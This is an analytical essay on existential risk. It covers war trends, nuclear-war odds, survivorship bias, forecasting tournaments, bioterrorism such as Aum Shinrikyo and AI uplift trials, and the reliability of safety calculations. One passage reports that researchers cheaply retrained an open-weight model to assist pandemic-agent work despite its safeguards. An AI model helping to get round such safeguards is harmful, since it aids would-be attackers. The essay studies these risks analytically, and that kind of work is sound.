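Pinker wrote *Fooled by Belligerence* in about 2012 in reply to an earlier note by Taleb, but it covers the main point. He says his book described what had happened and never claimed that a huge war was impossible. It also discussed fat tails at length. He agrees that the long peace could in principle be luck, but finds this unlikely because conquest had also almost vanished, conscription and military spending had fallen, and developed countries no longer planned wars against each other.

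This is a sensible way to argue, because the sizes and dates of past wars aren't the only evidence about war. Someone judging whether France will attack Germany should consider the European Union as well as the average gap between wars. But some of Pinker's evidence has weakened. He counted a Russian invasion of Europe among the events that had become less likely. Russia has since invaded Ukraine to take territory, and 2025 had a record number of conflicts between states.

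Pinker also wrote that war may be less likely than it was even though the worst imaginable war may be more destructive, and he concluded that asking whether the world is "safer" overall is meaningless. Cirillo and Taleb consider this incoherent, since the average includes the extremes. They compare it to calling nuclear weapons very safe because they kill only a small percentage of the time.

Cirillo and Taleb are right about expected deaths. If the chance of a great-power war halves and its likely death toll rises tenfold, expected deaths are five times higher. But Pinker's position is consistent, and he concedes that nobody can put "an upper bound on the damage" of a catastrophic war, which is the point that matters most for existential risk. Even if he is right about the trend, it doesn't limit the worst case.

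### Is the long peace a lucky run?

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset compared the periods before and after 1945, using public data from the Correlates of War project on 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. He built models in which the chances of war never change, and they fairly often produced a period as calm as the one since 1945.

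Large wars began about every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). In the worst part of that period, 1914 to 1939, one began every 2.7 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. Clauset thinks the calm has "simply balanced the books" after the earlier violence, and calculates that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant.

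This result depends partly on which rate of war counts as normal. At the rate of 1823–1939, about ten large wars would have begun in the 64 years after 1939, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%. At the average rate for the whole period, including the calm years, the chance is about 15%. These rough calculations ignore the size of each war, but they suggest that the evidence for change is closer to the usual threshold for statistical significance than "another 100 years" implies.

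The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a gloomier conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they are, apart from a fall in new conflicts at the end of the Cold War. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimates that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that one of them will kill more than 1% of humanity in battle. He thinks any war can become enormous as leaders who don't want to lose make a series of reasonable-looking decisions.

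Extending these curves much further gives strange results. Braumoeller's curve implies a chance of about 3 in 10,000 that any given war will kill eight billion people, or about a 1.5% chance of such a war per century. Clauset calculated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, though he told Nautilus (*Why our postwar long peace is fragile*) that nobody should use this as a prediction. Whether a war could kill billions depends on the weapons available and on what happens to food supplies afterwards, and a curve fitted to wars fought with muskets, artillery and bombers contains almost no information about either.

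Spagat and van Weezel think the critics have overstated their case, because failing to prove a change doesn't rule one out. The data fit Clauset's no-change model, but they would also fit a model in which wars with over 5 million battle deaths became extremely rare after 1945.

Unlike Clauset, they count civil wars as well as interstate ones, try 1950 as well as 1945 as the turning point, and measure deaths per 100,000 of world population. If nothing had changed in 1945, there would still be a 31% chance that none of the 212 wars begun in the next six decades would match the First World War by this measure. So the absence of a third world war is, by itself, weak evidence of a change. With 1950 as the turning point, they can reject the hypothesis of no change for many smaller sizes of war, including wars that kill more than 40 people per 100,000.

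Moving the date from 1945 to 1950 matters so much because two of the deadliest wars, the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, began between those years and are now counted in the earlier, more violent period. Choosing a date after looking at the data makes a difference easier to find, although other researchers who used an algorithm to search for turning points also found one at 1950, as well as others, including 1910 and possibly the 1830s.

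In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel later switched to Project Mars, a better list of wars, with 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. For the years before 1920, the older list, Correlates of War, generally counted a state only if Britain and France recognized it. Its interstate list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful.

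On that list, an average of 1.34 wars began each year up to 1950. That rate would have produced about 82 wars in the next 61 years, but there were only 49. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. Spagat and colleagues think one reason for the drop is that the Korean War, which came close to going nuclear, taught the superpowers to keep their conflicts limited.

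The evidence gets weaker as the wars get larger. Only 14 wars on the list killed more than 100,000 people in battle by the low estimates: three before 1900 (one every 33 years), seven between 1900 and 1950 (one every 7), and four since (one every 15). Wars this large have been rarer since 1950 than in the half-century before, but more common than in the nineteenth century. Adjusting for population makes the recent period look better. That adjustment is appropriate for measuring one person's risk of dying in a war, but less clearly appropriate for estimating how likely governments are to start a war that kills everyone.

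These data also stop in 2011. Spagat and colleagues calculated that the result for wars in the top quarter by size would no longer be statistically significant if four more wars that large occurred in the following 20 years. They thought the war in Ukraine already counted as one.

Newer studies haven't settled the matter. Clauset and colleagues compared each year's deaths in a war with the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008, and found that a tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as likely as an equally large decrease. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very deadly. The study found no such tendency in interstate wars, but it included only 18 that lasted more than a year. If this is right, fewer wars mean fewer chances of a catastrophe, but nobody can tell from a war's first year how large it will become.

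Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, ran a new algorithm for finding turning points on combat deaths from 1816 to 2007. It found breaks at 1913 and 1946, which they say supports the long peace. But they had set the algorithm to favor dates near 1914 and 1939, so breaks near the world wars are unsurprising. They also used a statistical model without a fat tail, which treats a cluster of enormous wars as a new era, when in fat-tailed data the cluster might arise by chance.

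I think conventional wars have probably become less frequent since about 1950. We have too little evidence about wars on the scale of the two world wars to say confidently whether they have also become less frequent, and there is no record of the kind of war that might end civilization.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk had been the same every year, the chance of 81 quiet years would be (1 − p)^81, where p is the annual risk:

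| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.99% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year. The usual standard rejects any rate that would have made this record less than 5% likely, which puts the annual risk below about 3.6%. But a risk just under that bound would still make nuclear war almost certain within a century.

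The record is much less useful for distinguishing an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. The years without nuclear war are 2.1 times as likely at the lower rate, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put about 68% on the lower one. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1. Yet nuclear war in the next century is likely at the higher rate and fairly unlikely at the lower one.

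A single estimate is possible, but it depends on what the estimator believed beforehand. Someone who began by thinking every annual rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should now put next year's risk at 1 in 83. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, leads to 1 in 164.

The risk of nuclear war surely hasn't been constant. Nobody could have fought a two-sided nuclear war before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the danger during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was presumably far above average. False alarms and crises that nearly ended in war are therefore evidence about the risk that a count of years without nuclear war leaves out. None of these figures measures the risk of extinction, which also depends on how large the war would be and whether the survivors could recover.

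### What survivors can learn

Émile Torres said in reply to Pinker that people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived. Cirillo and Taleb similarly point out that nobody would now be discussing their subject, the statistics of war, if there had been a nuclear war in 1960.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. The "shadow" is the part of history that no observers could have survived to see. Suppose a disaster strikes half of all planets with life, and observers arise on every planet it misses but on only one in ten that it strikes. Out of 200 planets, 110 then have observers, and 10 of those, or 9%, have evidence of the disaster, though it struck 50% of the 200. If the disaster always prevented observers from arising, no observers would find evidence of it in their own planet's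 past.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that there is no such bias in using the historical record to estimate catastrophic risks. For example, a person who has survived 20 rounds of Russian roulette should suspect that the gun is empty, even though they could never have observed any other outcome. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of surviving all 20 rounds is under 3%.

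The planet example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose we add 100 planets where the disaster can't happen to the 100 where it always happens and kills everyone nine-tenths of the time. Observers then survive on all 100 safe planets and 10 dangerous ones, so an observer who knows only that their planet has survived should think it is probably safe. Survival is therefore evidence of safety, even though counting past disasters gives a misleading estimate of how often they happen.

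A defender of the shadow can reply that this works only if both kinds of planet exist. If every planet is equally dangerous and there are enough of them, someone will survive somewhere and find a clean record, however great the danger. On this view, survivors can't learn anything about the risk from their own existence. Whether that is right depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and philosophers disagree about that.

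Anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because only survivors can study the past, matters less for nuclear war than it might seem. Billions of people were already alive in 1945, and most nuclear wars would have left some of them to record the event, so the bias applies only to the very worst cases. Even if there were no such bias, 81 years without a nuclear war would be a short record.

### The limit on natural risk

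*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, and this much longer record gives a much better answer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that if natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, the chance of lasting that long would be below one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be 10%. They concluded that the true annual rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century.

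If we count the roughly two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo*, the bound on natural extinction risk is ten times tighter, and the risk is probably less than 1 in 8,700 per century. This bound covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural dangers nobody has thought of, because it is based on survival rather than a list of causes. It also fits how long mammal species usually last.

They argue that the bound is unlikely to be an illusion caused by survivorship bias. One reason is that people could have asked this question much earlier in the history of the species. If natural extinction were likely in any given 10,000 years, most people who ever lived would belong to young species, and we would be surprised to find ourselves in one that had lasted at least 200,000 years.

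The same method shows how little we can learn about new dangers from survival. If nothing has gone wrong in N years, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is roughly 3/N. That bound is 1 in 67,000 after 200,000 years but 1 in 27 after 81 years, which is about 2,500 times weaker. For engineered pathogens or advanced AI, the record is shorter still and the technology keeps changing, so last year's survival may not be evidence about the same danger. Snyder-Beattie and his coauthors say they can offer no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors didn't face.

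### Estimates without a long record

Some people estimate the newer risks anyway. The best-known figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He meant his estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of about three.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked a larger group. Over several months, 169 people made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular dangers. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). These are the median answers beside Ord's:

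| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The columns measure slightly different things. Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, while the tournament counted only a fall in population below 5,000. This difference could explain some of the gap for AI, which might take control without killing everyone, but it can hardly explain why Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times the superforecasters'.

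Months of argument, with prizes for being persuasive, barely narrowed the differences between the two groups. This would not surprise David Deutsch, who rejects such probabilities altogether. A milder interpretation is that the participants shared most of the available facts but started with different ideas about how often the world changes drastically. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, which for human extinction is never, while specialists start from how the disaster would work. As the nuclear example shows, a short record doesn't rule out either approach.

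A few of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In a 2025 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but an AI did so in 2025. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI. It is weaker evidence against their forecasts of extinction, because the follow-up found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk.

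Ord revisited his estimates in a 2024 lecture. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he gave no new total.

The superforecasters' 1% is the lowest overall figure in the table, but it is still about a hundred times Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks over a century. Someone who thinks the total risk is no higher than the natural rate therefore disagrees with both Ord and the tournament's most skeptical group, and can't use humanity's long survival to show that they are wrong.

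## Whether destructive power is spreading to people who would use it

In the dialogue that Walker hosted, David Deutsch guessed that at most "one child in 100 million or something" becomes a serious danger to other people, which would be roughly 80 people in a population of about 8 billion. He was speaking loosely, and he meant to praise how well societies bring up their children.

How much danger 80 people pose depends on what each of them can do. Suppose each independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55% a year. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance instead, the combined risk is about 0.08% a year, which still adds up to almost 8% over a century.

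The answer changes if the same obstacle is holding all 80 back. Suppose none of them can succeed today, but there is a 1% chance each year that someone publishes a method that would work for all of them. Each person's chance of success this year is still 1%, and the combined risk is also about 1%, because they succeed or fail together. But once the method was public, catastrophe would be nearly certain.

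The claim that destructive power is spreading combines four quantities: how many people want mass destruction, how many can attempt it, how often attempts succeed, and how much harm defenses fail to prevent.

### The hardest step

Nuclear weapons have become far cheaper, but no small group has ever built one. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nielsen cites a Brookings estimate that the B83, a later American bomb up to 80 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research and testing. That was the price for a government that already had a nuclear weapons industry. Terrorists can't take advantage of the lower cost, because a few governments control nearly all the plutonium and enriched uranium. That control is the main barrier, but in his 2026 essay Nielsen calls the material "somewhat well controlled".

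The futurist Anders Sandberg looked for a trend toward more destructive individuals and did not find a strong one. He later modeled the problem for biology in *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), in which an actor must complete a chain of steps to release a dangerous organism. The model has a few very powerful actors, such as governments, and a great many weak ones, and power improves the odds at every step. Sandberg and Nelson found that a powerful actor is still the most likely to cause a release, but that weak actors can quickly become the main danger if the number of steps falls.

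Suppose a government has a 90% chance of getting through each step and an amateur has a 10% chance, and that a million amateurs try for every government. With ten steps, the government has about a 35% chance of success, while all the amateurs together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance. With five steps, the government's chance rises to 59%, but about ten amateurs succeed. With these invented numbers, halving the number of steps turns amateurs from a negligible danger into the main one.

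Sandberg and Nelson found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step limits people most. A technology that makes the easy steps easier therefore changes little, but one that gets around the hardest step could change the danger very quickly.

### A cult with money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the most extensive known biological weapons program of any private group. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert, and later one that only they would survive. After the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes, Asahara decided to start the apocalypse himself.

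The cult spent millions more on weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. In the early 1990s the cult released tons of homemade material in and around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves.

Bleek thinks that the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had. The head of the program had studied viruses but lacked the practical skill that comes from working with bacteria. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, adds that a paranoid, fantasy-prone group is badly suited to careful science. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* also blames fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious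 leadership. Members were interested in plasma guns and earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia to look for uranium. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

If people who want to end the world tend to be deluded, they will tend to be worse than average at doing it. Multiplying their number by an average person's chance of success would then overstate the danger.

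However, Aum also made nerve gas, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. Fox News' *Study* reports that an investigation led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, concluded that even seemingly marginal groups can succeed with persistence and luck. Slow police work also gave Aum time. Officers collected samples in 1993 after neighbors complained about a foul smell from a cult building, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

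Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls Aum's chemical and biological efforts "especially successful", but that is true only of the chemical ones. His worry that AI could increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence" is better founded. If Aum failed partly because its members had poor judgment, a cult with a sober and knowledgeable AI adviser might do better.

### The record of attacks

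There are few other cases to learn from. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, of mailing the letters that killed five Americans in 2001. If he did, one trained insider did more harm with bacteria than a cult with 10,000 members.

Data on attempts are a little better. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to get a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. For biological agents, 26 of 130 attempts succeeded, or 20%. These rates are probably too high, since many failures never become public. Terrorists who get a weapon may also fail to kill anyone with it. Only about one in ten terrorist attacks of any kind in the United States causes a death.

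The deadliest terrorist attack on record, on September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, and the attackers used hijacked airliners rather than a new weapon. Nobody has exceeded that toll in the 25 years since. If the danger had stayed constant since 1970, the deadliest attack would have had a 56% chance of coming by the end of 2001, because slightly more than half of the time since 1970 had passed by then. The attack's date is therefore what we would expect from a constant danger, but it is only weak evidence that the spread of destructive power isn't slowly raising it.

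*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* tries to estimate the risk of the worst attacks by extrapolating from past ones. In past chemical and biological attacks, an attack with ten times the toll was about a third as likely. If that pattern held for attacks of any size, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If there were one attack a year, and a disaster on that scale had a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the annual risk of extinction would be about 1 in 700,000.

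The paper itself calls this extrapolation naive. Its example of a large attack is Aum's, which injured thousands of people but killed few, so it extrapolates from thousands of injuries to billions of deaths. The estimate is useful mainly as a reminder that a short list of small attacks doesn't rule out an enormous one.

### What AI adds

Aum lacked practical skill, so the important question about AI and biology is whether AI can supply that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of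 the time, without the companies' safety filters.

Hardly anyone finished. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

AI did seem to help a little along the way. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

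The effect was small partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it was less useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on such biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The one exception was a long written virology test, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well.

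If the hardest step is what limits people, the laboratory trial is the better guide to the danger, because good answers are of little use to someone who can't put them into practice. But the trial tested the models of mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since. It also tested beginners working alone for two months, and the result might be different for a trained biologist or a group willing to spend longer.

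Companies can build their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Nielsen reports that a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining such a model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent.

AI faces fewer physical obstacles in hacking, because most of the difficulty lies in knowledge and skill. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability.

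The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a model can therefore give defenders a few months to repair their software, whereas controls on plutonium have lasted for decades. Hacking skills probably spread more easily than laboratory skills, but there is much less reason to think that hackers could kill as many people as a pandemic.

### Does it take a large organization?

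Walker suggested to Pinker that the worst or most incompetent people are the ones to worry about, not typical people. Pinker replied that a more sophisticated system takes a larger network of people to create, and that this network faces the same constraints as any company or institution. He thought a "teenager in his basement" was unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and the government combined.

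There is some evidence that large groups are easier to stop. Righetti cites a study in which lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, while groups were arrested after only 370. The more people know about a plot, the more likely someone is to talk or make a mistake.

But Pinker's argument is about creating a system, and using one can be far easier. Building an advanced AI model takes a large company, but one person can use a copy of an open-weight model, and Esvelt's group needed only a few hundred dollars to change how such a model behaves. Falling costs weaken Pinker's argument most when the finished product is information, which people can copy, and least for nuclear weapons, because every new bomb needs more plutonium or uranium. Biology is in between, since people can copy a genetic sequence but still have to do the laboratory work.

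Aum's size didn't make it accountable either. It had thousands of members and two dozen properties in Japan, and many of the people who worked in its weapons facilities probably didn't know what the facilities were for.

Pinker concedes part of this. He raised the question of whether defenders would outsmart someone who used AI to engineer a "supervirus", and answered, "I think we don't know."

### Multiplying the quantities together

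Righetti, a researcher at the institute GovAI, estimates all four quantities for one particular danger, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. These are the estimates without any major new help from AI:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% range | Quality of the evidence, according to Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 23,000–405,000 | High for education and money, low for laboratory skill |
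| Science graduates who would try, per 100 million each year | 3 | 0.3–30 | Low |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 10–40% | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | High, based on natural pandemics |

Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. The estimated chance of such an epidemic is about 0.15% a year (range 0.02% to 1.4%), or about 2,000 expected deaths a year. The median estimate from six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work was 0.1%.

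An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would kill about 0.03% of humanity, roughly 1/500 of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Righetti's figure is therefore an estimate of terrible but ordinary disasters, not of existential risk.

Righetti also considers a future AI that would enable another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them plan an attack. The number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to about 980,000, but the risk would rise only about sevenfold, to 1% a year. This is because most of the newly capable people wouldn't have biology doctorates, and Righetti thinks people without them are less likely to try.

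The models of mid-2025 seem to have fallen short of that. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, which Righetti helped to lead, the group with AI did slightly worse on the core tasks than the group without it. A rough calculation from the results puts the largest plausible gain at about 6 in every hundred. The comparison with Righetti's scenario is inexact, because the trial used different tasks and gave people less time.

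An AI that makes an attack possible probably won't raise the risk much unless it also makes the work quick. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of effort, about a third would keep going for three months and only 8% for a year. Cutting a two-year project to one year would therefore help few of them, but cutting it to three months would help many more.

The table's estimate of deaths looks well founded, but only for ordinary pandemics. Most of the averages Righetti compares are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding the small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. As with wars, then, much of the expected harm comes from disasters that are rare or have no precedent.

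We also cannot assume that the authorities would notice an attacker in time. Officials did not know about an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, until a building violation led them to it.

### Who would want to?

Of the four quantities, we know the least about how many people would want to attempt an attack and the most about how many could, at least if we count only those with the necessary education and money. Governments publish figures on both.

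Righetti uses several methods to estimate what share of science graduates would attempt to cause an epidemic each year. Past cases of people who sought biological agents suggest about 1 in 100 million. The figure is about 1 in 10 million if attempts are about as common as known American attempts to assassinate the president. An estimate based on how many people hold relevant extreme beliefs goes as low as 2 in 100 billion, while some experts and forecasters in a survey gave answers as high as 1 in 10,000. Righetti treats these last two figures, which differ by a factor of five million, as outer limits and suspects that some people misread the survey question.

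Righetti's estimate from past cases happens to match Deutsch's guess of one in 100 million, but Deutsch was guessing the share of people who are dangerous, while Righetti's figure is the share who would try each year. If everyone on Earth had the means, Righetti's rate would mean about 80 attempts a year.

Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

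Even a complete record of attempts would be hard to interpret, because people rarely attempt what they think is impossible. Bioterrorism may have been rare because hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, or because those who want to don't know how. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II* favors the second explanation and argues that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available. Righetti's model partly allows for this by assuming that science graduates try twice as often once AI has made success more likely.

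Some evidence supports the first explanation. As Rees would expect of groups with political aims, al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists toward weapons that don't spread from person to person. COVID-19 showed how much harm a new virus could do, yet it doesn't seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. But we can't learn much from either group about the fanatics Rees worries about, who think there are too many people.

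Lone attackers may also get too much attention. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the focus on individuals leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This fits Nelson's model with Sandberg, in which powerful actors are more likely to be the culprits as long as the task has many steps. Nielsen adds that few people want to blow up the world but many want power over others, and that competing for it could drive them to develop very dangerous technology.

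In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (Ćirković), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He therefore objects to treating the residual as a fixed group. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If he is right, a government that greatly expanded surveillance and policing to stop such people might also create more of them.

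Ćirković illustrates this with a novel and doesn't estimate how large the effect is. Aum also arose in a democracy, but its history supports the broader point that people can become dangerous. Its members had joined a peaceful group. In 1988 its leaders covered up an accidental death, and the next year they killed a man who wanted to leave. The inner circle then had crimes to hide, which made it harder for anyone to quit and easier to commit more. A count of the dangerous people in Japan a few years earlier would probably have missed nearly all of them.

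## Whether fallible people can manage a danger that allows no second attempt

People can also cause a catastrophe by mistake. Engineers usually cope with their fallibility by learning from what goes wrong. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in commercial service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other and killed 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until it burst. They found that metal fatigue had cracked the cabin, and designers built later airliners to withstand such fatigue.

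People could learn this lesson from the crashes only because most of those who build and fly airliners were still alive. Investigators also had to notice the failure and find its cause before too many more occurred, and the next airliner had to be similar enough for the lesson to apply. David Deutsch's rule against destroying the means of correcting mistakes covers the first condition, survival. If an error would kill everyone, people have to learn how to avoid it from theory, tests and smaller failures, any of which can mislead them.

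### Two nuclear calculations

In the summer of 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon worked out that this was extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin finished a fuller calculation in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

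A nuclear fire can spread through air only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot air loses it. The three physicists assumed a high reaction rate and still found that the air would radiate its energy away too quickly at any temperature. But they concluded that the argument's complexity and lack of a good experimental basis made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

Eight years later American weapon designers badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954. They expected about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, and got 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb's fuel. The designers had treated it as almost inert, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fuses easily, so the bomb had much more fuel than planned. Fallout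 reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Toby Ord compares the two cases in *The Precipice* and says that getting one calculation right and one wrong isn't reliable enough to risk humanity's future on, though it doesn't mean the atmosphere had a 50% chance of catching fire.

The calculation about the atmosphere was easier to get right in one respect, because the physicists of 1946 needed only an upper limit and could make a pessimistic assumption wherever they were unsure. Castle Bravo's designers needed an accurate figure. But pessimistic assumptions don't protect against a reaction that nobody has thought of, and Castle Bravo's designers had overlooked one.

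### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a report calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and his coauthors point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument, the overall chance is:

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report had put the risk at one in a trillion, the overall risk would still be about one in a million.

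The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are also never retracted.

One of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists used the fact that cosmic rays have done no harm, which Rees also cites, to put the risk of a disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

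The physicists' safety argument relied partly on the fact that Earth had survived so far. This was a flaw, because any observers would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

So the argument was flawed, but its conclusion still seems to have been true, as often happens. The most important number in the formula is therefore the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is also the hardest to estimate. If that chance is 1 in 100 million rather than 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds almost nothing to the risk, and the report's figure of one in a billion is about right. The formula can't show that a collider is dangerous, but it does show that a tiny calculated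 risk is reassuring only if people have some other reason to expect safety if the calculation is wrong.

Physicists later gave several such reasons for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which Ord and colleagues use as their main test case. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars by the same process. Each argument applies if the ones before it fail. One of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of odds below 1 in 10^40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Quoting such a small number can create too much confidence, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far greater.

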